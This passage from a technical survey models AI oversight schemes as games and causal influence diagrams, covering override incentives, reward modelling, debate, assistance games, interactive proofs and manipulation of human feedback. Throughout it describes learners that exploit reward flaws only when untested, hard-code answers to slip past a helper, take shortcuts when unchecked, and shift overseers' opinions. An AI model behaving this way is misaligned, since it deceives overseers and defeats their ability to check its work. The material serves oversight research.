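Kenton and colleagues redraw the reward maximiser's diagram because an arrow from the override rule to the policy could suggest that the agent sees the override before it acts. In their version, the agent's decision leads to a separate chance node for the action carried out. Only the mechanised graph shows that the agent's decision rule responds to the override rule. A Q-learner's decision rule would not respond to it, even though overrides affect the reward, so a Q-learner breaks the assumption that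 players give best responses.

The main experiment tests oversight by simulation. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in each case, and aborting earns −3. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation and forces it to abort if it exploits the flaw there. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in the table follow from these rewards and the 10% chance of getting the opposite choice.

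| Algorithm | Preferred setting | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose the real task and completed it honestly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well in the test and exploiting the flaw outside it, although it needed far more training data. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

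Ignoring overrides isn't always good. In two small grid worlds, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, but they also drank whisky that made most of their later moves random. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. A designer can get the better behaviour in both cases by choosing what to record. If the training data contain the move the agent intended after drinking, rather than the one it made, Q-learning treats the whisky's effects as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

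These results are about classes of algorithms and don't transfer directly to current language models, which developers commonly train with policy-gradient methods. These methods make actions more likely if they lead to higher rewards. Langlois and Everitt ran one small experiment with REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method. The agent chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favoured whichever options the agent's policy made least likely. Q-learning always chose the first option and averaged −0.46, while the evolution strategy learned to prefer the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost equally between the first two options and averaged −0.54. It didn't ignore the modification as Q-learning did, but it didn't learn to use it either. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

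With policy gradients, what the learner learns can depend heavily on how engineers record overrides. In the checking game, suppose the overseer takes over whenever a check finds a shortcut, and the learner then earns 0. The method compares each reward with a baseline b, often the average reward. If the engineers keep the caught shortcuts in the training data, the pressure towards shortcuts is proportional to 0.4 − q, where q is the checking rate. Checking more than 40% of the work therefore discourages shortcuts, as before.

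If the engineers discard those cases because the learner didn't finish the task, the pressure is proportional to 0.4 − q(1 − b). The remaining data contain only honest work, worth 0.6, and successful shortcuts, worth 1, so their average value, b, is at least 0.6. The pressure is therefore towards shortcuts at every checking rate below 100%, and the learner behaves as if nobody ever intervened.

### One player or two

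If a company uses copies of one model as both learner and helper, drawing them as separate players may be wrong, because they might act as if they had pooled their payoffs.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a criterion for treating several agents as one. They define a system as an agent, relative to a utility function and a notion of rationality such as best response, if its decision rule is always a rational response for that utility. Every system meets this definition for some utility function, because any behaviour is optimal if the utility is constant. They therefore distinguish *non-trivial* agents, whose behaviour differs between at least two settings of the rest of the game.

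A group is a *collective agent* if a simpler model with one agent in place of the group makes the same predictions. To test this, we need a way to translate outcomes and interventions from the detailed model into the simple one. We can then either intervene in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and solve the simple model under it. Both methods must give the same probabilities for every intervention that has a translation.

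Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, meet this criterion in a one-step example. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and its only objective is accuracy. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither has the reward itself as its objective, but the pair behaves exactly like one agent that maximises it. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that the two-player and one-player diagrams were both accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-player diagram is a valid simplification of the two-player one. An overseer who examined only the separate objectives of the two parts could miss the objective of the whole system.

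Sharing a goal isn't enough to make two agents a single agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both. Two agents that only give best responses to each other can keep choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. They become a collective agent if each chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice.

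Kenton and colleagues' algorithm can't distinguish two players who share a utility from a single player. When they apply it to an assistance game, it wrongly merges the human and the robot into one player.

A group can also act as a single agent when its members have different goals. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. The error was 88.6% smaller than when assuming no change if each country adopted its median vote, but 9.3% larger if a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. Whether a country behaved like an agent therefore depended on how its citizens reached decisions as well as on what they wanted.

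Jørgensen and colleagues mention agents that interact with copies of themselves, but leave the details to future work. Shared weights don't settle whether the copies count as one player or two, because one model can learn to behave differently when its prompt assigns it a different role. How training assigns the rewards matters more. If the learner's reward affects only what the model learns as learner, and the helper's reward only what it learns as helper, a diagram with two players is a reasonable start, although changes to shared weights may carry over from one role to the other. If training credits both roles with the sum of the rewards, both have the same payoff.

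An experiment modelled on the discovery algorithm could distinguish these cases in the checking game by fixing the learner's shortcut rate, say at 50%, and retraining only the helper. A helper with its own payoff gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average from each check, so it always checks, however much the learner values approval.

A helper with the pooled payoff also counts the approval that the learner loses. If approval is worth 1, the lost approval cancels the reward for finding a shortcut, leaving a loss of 0.2 per check, so the helper never checks. If approval is worth only 0.5, each check gains 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) − 0.2 = 0.05, so the helper always checks. A helper that changes its checking rate when only the learner's payoff changes is therefore not the separate player in the diagram.

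The theory of collective agency covers equilibria, not the process of learning, and agents that train together can cycle without reaching an equilibrium. The theory also doesn't yet predict in general when a collective agent will form. One result shows that parts whose decision rules never change can't form a non-trivial collective agent, provided that the simple model preserves the differences between the observations on which they act. That result doesn't apply to a learner and a helper that are still training together. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents only as a possible application, so whether deployed agents collude is a separate empirical question.

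### Does a trained network maximise anything?

One objection to giving a trained network a utility node in any diagram is that training adjusts the network's weights without guaranteeing that it will pursue a single fixed goal. Langlois and Everitt's results support this objection, since their Q-learner averaged −2.6 in the simulation experiment although it could have earned 1.8 by working honestly. We also can't infer the network's utility from its behaviour alone, because many utilities can explain the same choices.

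The usual reply is that the utility node describes what training selects for, regardless of any goals the network itself may have. This fits Kenton and colleagues' view that the agent is the training process, and Agarwal and colleagues likewise define incentives by the training signal. It also makes the diagram testable, because we can change the payoffs, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the diagram predicts.

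The reply is good, but the modeller still has to identify what training selects for, which may not be the reward the designers wrote down. For the Q-learner, it is the reward the agent would earn if nobody overrode its actions. A modeller who used the actual reward in the diagram would wrongly predict that the agent learns to avoid overrides. Jørgensen and colleagues' framework also allows the modeller to replace exact best responses with approximate ones or with a gradient-based learning rule. This is more realistic for neural networks, but the diagram predicts almost nothing if the rule permits almost any behaviour.

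Even a correct account of training may not be enough to predict what the model does after deployment. Suppose the helper checks half of the learner's work during training, and every prompt mentions the checks. A learner that is always honest earns 0.6, and so does one that is honest only when the prompt mentions checks. Training therefore favours neither, and the training-time diagram can't be used to distinguish them. If the company then deploys the model with a prompt that doesn't mention checks, the first learner will still be honest, but the second will take shortcuts.

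## What the helper is paid for: oversight schemes drawn as games

The helper in the checking game earns 1 for each shortcut it finds. In other schemes, an AI system might earn a high rating from a human, win an argument, share the human's own payoff or try to convince a sceptical examiner. We can compare these schemes by who makes the decisions, who sees what, what each player is rewarded for, and who moves or commits first.

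*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) answered most of these questions for the main proposals of the time by drawing each proposal as an influence diagram that leaves out the training algorithm.

### Reward modelling

In *reward modelling*, people give feedback on a learner's behaviour, and a model trained on that feedback supplies the learner's reward. The feedback can consist of comparisons, demonstrations or numerical ratings. The diagram has one node for the human's preferences and repeats four others at every time step i:

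- *Preferences* (Θᴴ) is a chance node for what the human wants, which the learner can't observe.
- *State* (Sᵢ) is a chance node that depends on the previous state and action.
- *Action* (Aᵢ) is the learner's decision, and the learner sees the current state when it chooses.
- *Feedback* (Dᵢ) is a chance node that depends on the preferences and on every state and action so far.
- *Reward* (Rᵢ) is the learner's utility, which depends on the current state and all earlier feedback.

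The last two nodes follow the equations

Dᵢ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sᵢ, Aᵢ; Θᴴ) and Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁),

where G is the process that produces feedback and M is the reward model. The reward model has no node of its own because leaving it out doesn't change how the other nodes are related. The preferences do need a node, since they affect every piece of feedback and so make the pieces correlated.

The learner is the only player, and the human is part of the fixed process G. No arrow runs directly from the preferences to the reward, so the preferences affect the reward only through the feedback. If people approve of bad work, the learner gains by producing it. The learner's actions also affect later feedback, so the learner has a way to manipulate its own reward.

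### Recursive reward modelling

People can't give good feedback on work they don't understand. In *recursive reward modelling*, people first train a helper by reward modelling, for example to review code, and then use its reviews to judge a more capable learner. The scheme therefore depends on human judgement both when people rate the reviews and when they rely on them.

Everitt and colleagues don't draw a separate diagram for this scheme. They treat the earlier systems as part of the feedback process G, because drawing them as players made the diagram more complicated without adding much insight. This is reasonable for a helper that has finished training, which is a chance node anyway. But it hides the route by which the helper's mistakes reach the learner, so the illustration below draws that route in full:

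ratings of the helper's reviews → helper's reward → helper's policy → review of the learner's work → human feedback → learner's reward

Suppose a learner has the payoffs of the checking game and can take two shortcuts, skipping the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. The helper reviews all the work, and the overseer approves anything the helper doesn't complain about. The people who trained the helper recognised skipped tests, but they mistook complaints about hard-coded answers for false alarms and gave them low ratings. The helper therefore learned to report only skipped tests.

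If hard-coded answers made up 5% of the shortcuts in the developers' trial, the helper caught the other 95% and looked excellent. But the learner gets 0 for skipping tests, 0.6 for honest work and 1 for hard-coding the answers, because the helper misses hard-coding. After training against this helper, the learner hard-codes every answer and none of its shortcuts are caught.

As in the original game, a shortcut stops being worthwhile once the learner expects to be caught more than 40% of the time, but here the chance of being caught must exceed 40% for every kind of shortcut. A helper that catches a random half of each kind would keep the learner honest, although it would do much worse in the trial. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a helper will work once the learner adapts. The developers should measure the helper's accuracy separately for each kind of shortcut, and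 measure it again on the trained learner's work.

The error can also pass to the next round. If the developers use the finished learner as a helper for an even more capable system, and people rate the learner's reviews with the first helper's assistance, hard-coded answers may go unnoticed at every step.

*Iterated distillation and amplification* has a similar structure. A weaker system answers simple questions, a human combines its answers into an approximate answer to a hard question, and a stronger system trains on the result. The stronger system then answers the simple questions in the next round. Errors in this scheme spread through the training labels.

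### Debate: a rival who wins by finding flaws

Checking some answers against reality would take too long or do too much harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of asking how to ensure a healthy climate in 100 years. Waiting a century to reward the system would be impractical, and following bad advice in the meantime would be harmful. In *debate*, two AI systems argue over the answer, and the one that convinces the user earns the reward.

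The diagram starts with a chance node for the user's question, Q. Each debater k has decision nodes, Aᵢᵏ, for its statements, and it can respond to what its opponent has already said. The user's judgement of the debate, J, determines the debaters' utilities, R¹ and R². The user is not a player in this diagram because the judgement is a chance node. Each debater is a learner, and its opponent acts as the helper.

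Suppose a debater that knows of a flaw in its opponent's answer wins 30% of the time if it says nothing and 80% of the time if it points out the flaw. With a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, pointing it out raises the debater's expected payoff by 0.5 and lowers its opponent's by the same amount. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

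This way of rewarding the debaters also makes collusion less attractive. The learner and helper in the checking game can raise their joint payoff by colluding, but two debaters can't because their rewards always sum to 1. Any agreement to keep quiet about a flaw therefore leaves at least one of them no better off. The argument requires each debater to care only about its own reward in this debate. If training credited each debater with the sum of their rewards, each would get 1 whatever they said and have no reason to disclose anything.

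In the diagram, the rewards depend on the truth only through the user's judgement, so a debater can also gain by inventing a flaw. If inventing a flaw would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 60%, it will do so whenever it can't find a real one. Its opponent has an equally strong incentive to expose the invention, but this helps only if the user can follow the rebuttal. Theorems about debate therefore make assumptions about the judge, and researchers have used trained models to test whether those assumptions are realistic.

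### Assistance games: one payoff, known only to the human

In an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human and the AI system receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on. The diagram that Everitt and colleagues draw contains:

- a chance node for the human's preferences (Θᴴ), with an information link to each of the human's decisions;
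- a state at each time step, which depends on the previous state and on both players' previous actions;
- a decision node for the human and another for the agent at each step, with information links that let the agent see what the human has done;
- a shared utility node at each step, which depends on the state and the preferences.

In reward modelling, the human's preferences affect the reward only through the feedback. In an assistance game, an arrow runs directly from the preferences to the reward, and the human's actions are only evidence about those preferences. Misleading the human therefore doesn't change what counts as success. The agent never observes its reward, so it may still be unsure at the end how well it did.

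Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game formally as a Markov game between a human H and an assistant R. It consists of:

- a set of states S, and sets of actions Aᴴ and Aᴿ for the two players;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, which describe the goal;
- a distribution p(s₁, θ) from which the initial state and the goal are drawn;
- transition probabilities p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ);
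- a shared reward R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The human's policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) depends on the state and the goal. The assistant's policy πᴿ(aᴿ | h) depends on the history h of states and actions, but not on θ. Both players want to maximise

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)].

Any pair of policies that maximises J is a Nash equilibrium, but worse equilibria can also exist. If the assistant ignores the human, the human has no reason to spend effort on signalling, and if the human never signals, the assistant loses nothing by ignoring the human.

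A helper with this payoff would report a flaw whenever the human would be better off knowing about it. But someone has to reward the helper according to θ, which only the human knows. Developers can avoid this problem during training by using a simulated human whose goal they chose.

### AssistanceZero: building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues used this approach to train an assistant in an environment based on the video game Minecraft. The human has a blueprint for a house, and the assistant must infer the design from what the human builds. They place and break blocks on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, with ten block types including air. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20.

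PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. The shared reward depends on both the human's and the assistant's moves, and even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. It separates working out the human's goal from deciding what to do. A neural network outputs the probability of each assistant action, the expected future reward, and predictions of the human's goal and next action. A search procedure uses these outputs to simulate possible sequences of moves and choose the most promising one.

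The table gives average results with a simulated human on 1,000 houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped PPO slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because it might give the assistant an incentive to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The game would also no longer be an assistance game, because the players would not share a payoff.

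The assistant's quality also depends on the simulated human. Models that maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their moves poorly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted moves better but built too slowly. The final version combined imitation with planning and came close to real people on both measures.

In a study, human participants rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. With the first assistant, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often worked out the mistake and removed the other misplaced ones. The study didn't include an assistant trained with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply when two players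 act together.

These results show that assistance games are workable with a very large number of goals, but they don't test scalable oversight, because the participants knew exactly which house they wanted and could easily see a wrong block. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models, with a second model judging whether the assistant completed the task, or hidden tests checking its code. The assistant's payoff would then depend on the judge or the tests, so their mistakes would matter just as mistakes in a reward model do.

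### Learning to cooperate without a shared language

AssistanceZero trains against a fixed model of the human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when both players learn. In each of T rounds, the human sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The preferences can change from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins.

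They measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward the players earned).

With α = 1, regret compares what the players earned with everything the best pair would have earned. The guarantees use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Under them, regret grows more slowly than T, so in the long run the players earn on average at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

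Finding the best pair of policies is hard because there are so many. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. The problem becomes easier if we treat the assistant's policy as a menu that lists its response to each human action. The human picks the entry that gives the highest reward. Adding an entry helps less when the menu already contains good options, a property called *submodularity*. Fast approximation methods exist for problems with this property.

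The method solves a relaxed problem, in which menu entries can be fractional, and then uses random choices to turn the solution into an actual menu. A simple case shows where 1 − 1/e comes from. Suppose each of k human actions has one response that would satisfy a particular preference, and the relaxed solution gives each of those responses a weight of 1/k. The weights add up to 1, so the relaxed problem counts the preference as fully satisfied. But if the method chooses each entry independently, the chance that at least one of them satisfies the preference is

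1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ.

This is 75% for two actions and about 65% for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e as k increases.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt this. The players' interests are identical, so the limit comes from the difficulty of the computation. It applies to the worst case, and players may do much better than 63% in a particular game.

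The players also have to coordinate. In the proposed solution, the human changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly to each change. The regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players agree on a code beforehand, the human can use a sequence of actions to tell the assistant which policy to adopt, and the regret grows only as T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 without a code and 0.01 with one. Whether the players can achieve the T^(1/2) rate without a code is an open question.

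Three assumptions limit what these guarantees imply for oversight. First, the human must follow a particular algorithm, which real people may not do. Second, the assistant sees the true reward after every round, unlike the agent in Everitt and colleagues' diagram, and an overseer who could supply that reward wouldn't need much help. Third, only the human has private information. In scalable oversight, the AI system usually knows things about its work that the human doesn't, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave that case for future research.

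### Provers and verifiers

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker, trusted *verifier* that a claim is true, and the verifier can ask questions before it decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study versions in which both are neural networks. Their main example is checking whether a program meets its specification. The prover is the system being overseen, and the verifier is the overseer, or a helper if a human relies on its verdict.

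A proof system has two kinds of error:

- The *completeness error*, c, is the highest probability that the verifier rejects a correct program.
- The *soundness error*, s, is the highest probability that it accepts an incorrect program, whatever the prover says.

The system is *valid* if c + s is less than 1. This is a weak requirement, since a verifier that rejects correct programs 40% of the time and accepts incorrect ones 50% of the time would meet it. But such a verifier accepts correct programs 60% of the time and incorrect ones only 50%, so it can tell the two apart by repeating the process enough times with fresh random choices.

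In the basic protocol, *nip*, the prover and verifier take turns sending messages. The verifier's loss is c + s and the prover's is c − s, with both errors measured for the policies the players actually use. Both players therefore want the verifier to accept correct programs, but the prover also wants it to accept incorrect ones. Unlike the helper in the checking game, the prover loses by revealing a flaw, so the verifier has to ask questions that are hard to answer convincingly if the program is wrong.

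### Why it matters that the verifier commits first

Suppose the prover can supply a checkable proof whenever a program is correct, but always sends the same empty reassurance. The verifier ignores every message and rejects every program, so c = 1 and s = 0. If the verifier can't judge programs by itself, it can't reduce the sum of its errors by changing its policy alone. The prover can't gain by changing its messages either, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though it isn't a valid proof system.

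Now suppose the verifier commits to accepting a program only if it comes with a proof that passes a check. The prover's best response is to supply a proof whenever one exists, and both errors fall to zero. A verifier that commits first would never choose to reject everything. In the Stackelberg equilibrium that Hammond and Adam-Day use, the verifier also assumes that a prover with several best responses will pick the one that is worst for the verifier.

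They restate an earlier result by Cem Anil and colleagues for a protocol called *adp*, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. If some deterministic verifier can do the job without errors, then:

- every valid proof system is a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium need not be valid;
- a proof system is valid exactly when it is a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier.

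Hammond and Adam-Day argue that the second result fails once the verifier may make random errors. Players in adp minimise their average loss, so a verifier may tolerate many errors on rare inputs to do well on common ones. Nip uses the worst-case loss instead. Hammond and Adam-Day's main theorem is that if a problem has a valid proof system, a pair of policies is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier.

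"Approximate" matters here because the theorem sets the players' tolerances according to how good the best valid system is. If that system makes no errors, the prover's tolerance is 1, which is as large as the gap between a perfect verifier and one that rejects everything. The theorem therefore guarantees validity only in the weak sense of c + s < 1, not that the verifier is accurate on a single run.

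Finding such an equilibrium is also difficult. Developers can't test every input, so they must either assume that the problem is regular enough for average performance to be informative or train an adversary to look for the hardest cases. To imitate commitment, they can update the prover much faster than the verifier, so each version of the verifier faces a prover that has adapted to it. Under suitable conditions, this converges to an equilibrium that is at least locally stable.

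### One prover, two provers or a debate

Hammond and Adam-Day compare seven protocols. The last column of the table gives the class of problems that each could handle in theory, assuming provers with unlimited computing power and a fast verifier that can make random choices.

| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Messages | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adp | 1 | 1 | One message, then a verdict | NP |
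| Merlin–Arthur classifier (mac) | 2 | 1 | One message, then a verdict | MA |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | Many | PSPACE |
| nip | 1 | 1 | Many | PSPACE |
| mnip | 2 | 1 | Many | NEXP |
| zk-nip | 1 | 3 | Many | PSPACE |
| zk-mnip | 2 | 3 | Many | NEXP |

NP contains problems whose positive answers have short proofs that are easy to check, and MA allows the check to be random and occasionally wrong. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP is larger still and includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

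In mac, the verifier receives a message from either a helpful or an unhelpful prover and isn't told which. In mnip, two provers with the same payoff answer the verifier's questions separately. They may plan their answers and share random numbers beforehand, but they can't communicate during questioning, so the verifier can catch contradictions even though the provers aren't rivals. A company could try this with two copies of one model, but it would have to make sure they couldn't secretly exchange messages. The two "zk" protocols add verifiers to test whether the prover reveals anything beyond the answer, such as information that would help someone copy the model.

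### What happened in the experiments

In the first experiment, the agents had to decide whether two small graphs were the same apart from the labels on their nodes. The verifier's network was too limited to solve every case alone. With nip, verifiers learned to classify the valid cases almost perfectly, but adp, debate and mnip brought no improvement. This task suits nip because the verifier can pick a node in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. The verifier can't ask questions in adp, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

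The second experiment used 4,877 Python programming problems, each with a correct solution and a version into which a language model had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the conversations that had earned it a reward.

Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. Nip and mnip improved accuracy the most, by around 11%. The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time, since repetition can't correct those errors. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and mnip did best.

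Debate did worse than nip and mnip partly because its verifier learned to reject too often. One debater only has to point to a single bug, while the other has to defend the whole program. The training method made this bias worse because the verifier trained only on conversations in which it had reached the right verdict, so if it rejected most programs, most of its examples were rejections.

To correct this, the researchers replaced the verifier's verdict with the right answer in 80% of the training conversations at first, then reduced that share to zero. The worst-case results improved for every protocol, especially debate. The lone verifier's average accuracy also rose considerably, while the protocols' averages changed little. Some of the original 11% advantage may therefore reflect poor training of the lone verifier rather than a benefit of interaction.

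The experiments are less demanding than the theory. They didn't use the methods for worst-case training or verifier commitment, so they don't show that the models reached the equilibrium in the theorem. The verifier also trained on examples labelled by running test cases. For tasks that nobody can label, developers would have to train on easier ones and hope that the verifier's skill carried over. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their method as a guarantee of safety, and note that it trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

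### The schemes side by side

A helper's reason to disclose a flaw depends on the scheme. In the checking game it earns a fixed reward for disclosing, in debate disclosing makes it more likely to win, and in an assistance game disclosing serves a goal it shares with the human. A helper trained by recursive reward modelling discloses only the kinds of flaw its raters rewarded, and a prover has no reason to disclose any.

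| Scheme | Who decides | Who sees what | Who is paid for what | Who moves or commits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking game | Learner and helper | Neither sees the other's choice; overseer sees findings | Learner for approval, less the effort of honest work; helper for shortcuts found, less the cost of checks | Neither; overseer's rule is fixed |
| Reward modelling | Learner | Learner sees the state but not the preferences; human sees the learner's behaviour | Learner for what the reward model predicts people will like | Human feedback trains the reward model, then the learner adapts |
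| Recursive reward modelling | Helper during its own training, then learner | Human sees the learner's work and the helper's review | Helper for reviews that people rate highly; learner for the resulting feedback | Helper trains first, then the learner adapts to it |
| Debate | Two debaters | Both see the question and earlier statements; judge sees the debate | Each debater for winning | Judge's rule is fixed, then the debaters respond to each other |
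| Assistance game | Human and assistant | Human knows the goal; assistant sees the human's actions | Both for achieving the human's goal | No general rule; AssistanceZero fixes the human model first |
| One prover (nip) | Prover and verifier | Both see the program and the messages; only the prover can judge the program unaided | Verifier for correct verdicts; prover for acceptance | Verifier commits, then the prover responds |
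| Two provers (mnip) | Two provers and verifier | Each prover sees only its own conversation; verifier sees both | Verifier for correct verdicts; both provers for acceptance | Verifier commits, then the provers agree on a joint strategy |

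## Incentives to manipulate or deceive the overseer

In reward modelling, the learner can gain by influencing people's feedback instead of improving its work. Developers can find incentives like this in an influence diagram before training. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives graphical tests for what an agent would gain by knowing, what it would respond to, and what it would gain by influencing.

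### Reading incentives from a diagram

One example is a university's model for predicting applicants' grades. An applicant's race affects which high school they attended, the school affects their education, and their education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. The model's inputs are the applicant's school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions.

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by seeing it before deciding. The test for this adds an information link from the variable to the decision, then treats the decision and everything else the agent sees as known. The variable passes if an unblocked path connects it to a utility node downstream of the decision. The school passes, but gender and race do not. Race fails because it affects grades only through the school, which is already an input to the model.

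There is a *response incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change in the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. A variable passes the test for this if a directed path still leads from it to the decision after the information links from observations that fail the first test are removed. Race passes because it has a path to the decision through the school, so an optimal model would respond to race even though it would gain nothing by learning an applicant's race. Hiding the school removes this incentive, but race then has value of information, so the model would use any other data that revealed race.

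There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if the agent can affect its utility by influencing X. Formally, let X_d be the value X would take if the agent chose d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

for some decision d, where pa is what the agent sees when it chooses. On the left, X behaves as if the agent had chosen d, while everything else follows from the agent's actual choice. The graphical test is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

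Each test is sound and complete in the same sense as the test for strategic relevance, so a variable that passes may still carry no incentive under the game's actual probabilities and payoffs.

If the helper's checking rate in the checking game is fixed at 40%, the learner makes the only decision. Check has value of information for the learner, because a path runs from Check through Finding and Approval to the learner's payoff. Seeing Check would raise the learner's expected utility from 0.6 to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84, because it could take shortcuts only when its work would go unchecked. Developers could use the test to identify the risk of a leaked checking schedule before any learner had exploited one.

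### A reward that depends on an opinion

Now suppose the overseer judges the work partly by the learner's explanation. The learner can write a plain explanation, which wins approval half the time, or a confident one, which wins approval 80% of the time but takes extra effort worth 0.1. Approval is worth 1. The diagram has the path

explanation → overseer's opinion → learner's reward,

so it allows an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's opinion. With these numbers, the incentive is real. The learner gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from the confident explanation. If it wrote the same explanation but the overseer reacted as if it were plain, it would get only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

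The test doesn't show whether the influence is harmful, because an accurate explanation that corrects the overseer's mistake works through the same path as a misleading one. The closely related concept of *intention* has the same limitation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, but such a path doesn't prove intention.

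A designer can sometimes remove the causal path that creates the incentive to manipulate. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It can gain more reward by changing users' opinions so that their clicks become easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The system still gains by showing posts the user would like, but no longer by changing the user's opinions. However, the incentive returns if the model learns from users whose opinions the system has already changed.

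The main limit of these tests is that their complete versions cover only one decision. This is enough for many prediction problems and for choosing one policy in a Markov decision process. With several decisions, one can fix the policies for all but one, as in the example with the 40% checking rate, but the answer then applies only to those fixed policies. If the helper never checked, seeing Check would be worth nothing to the learner. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the tests can't compare the strengths of incentives and that they require the designer to know the causal structure.

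### Manipulating the human who trains another AI

With several players, an AI system can gain by influencing feedback meant for another system. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) studies assistants that learn their goals from humans. An assistant that changes how another assistant's human behaves can change the goal that the other assistant learns.

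Ward (2021) gave two graphical conditions in an earlier talk with almost the same title. First, a directed path must run from the manipulator's decision, through the other human's decision and the other assistant's decision, to the manipulator's reward. Second, the manipulator's decision must have a path to the reward of the team it targets.

In the *vaccine game*, there are two teams, M (the manipulator) and T (the target), each with a human and an AI assistant. Team j's reward is

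Rⱼ = θⱼN₁ + (1 − θⱼ)N₂,

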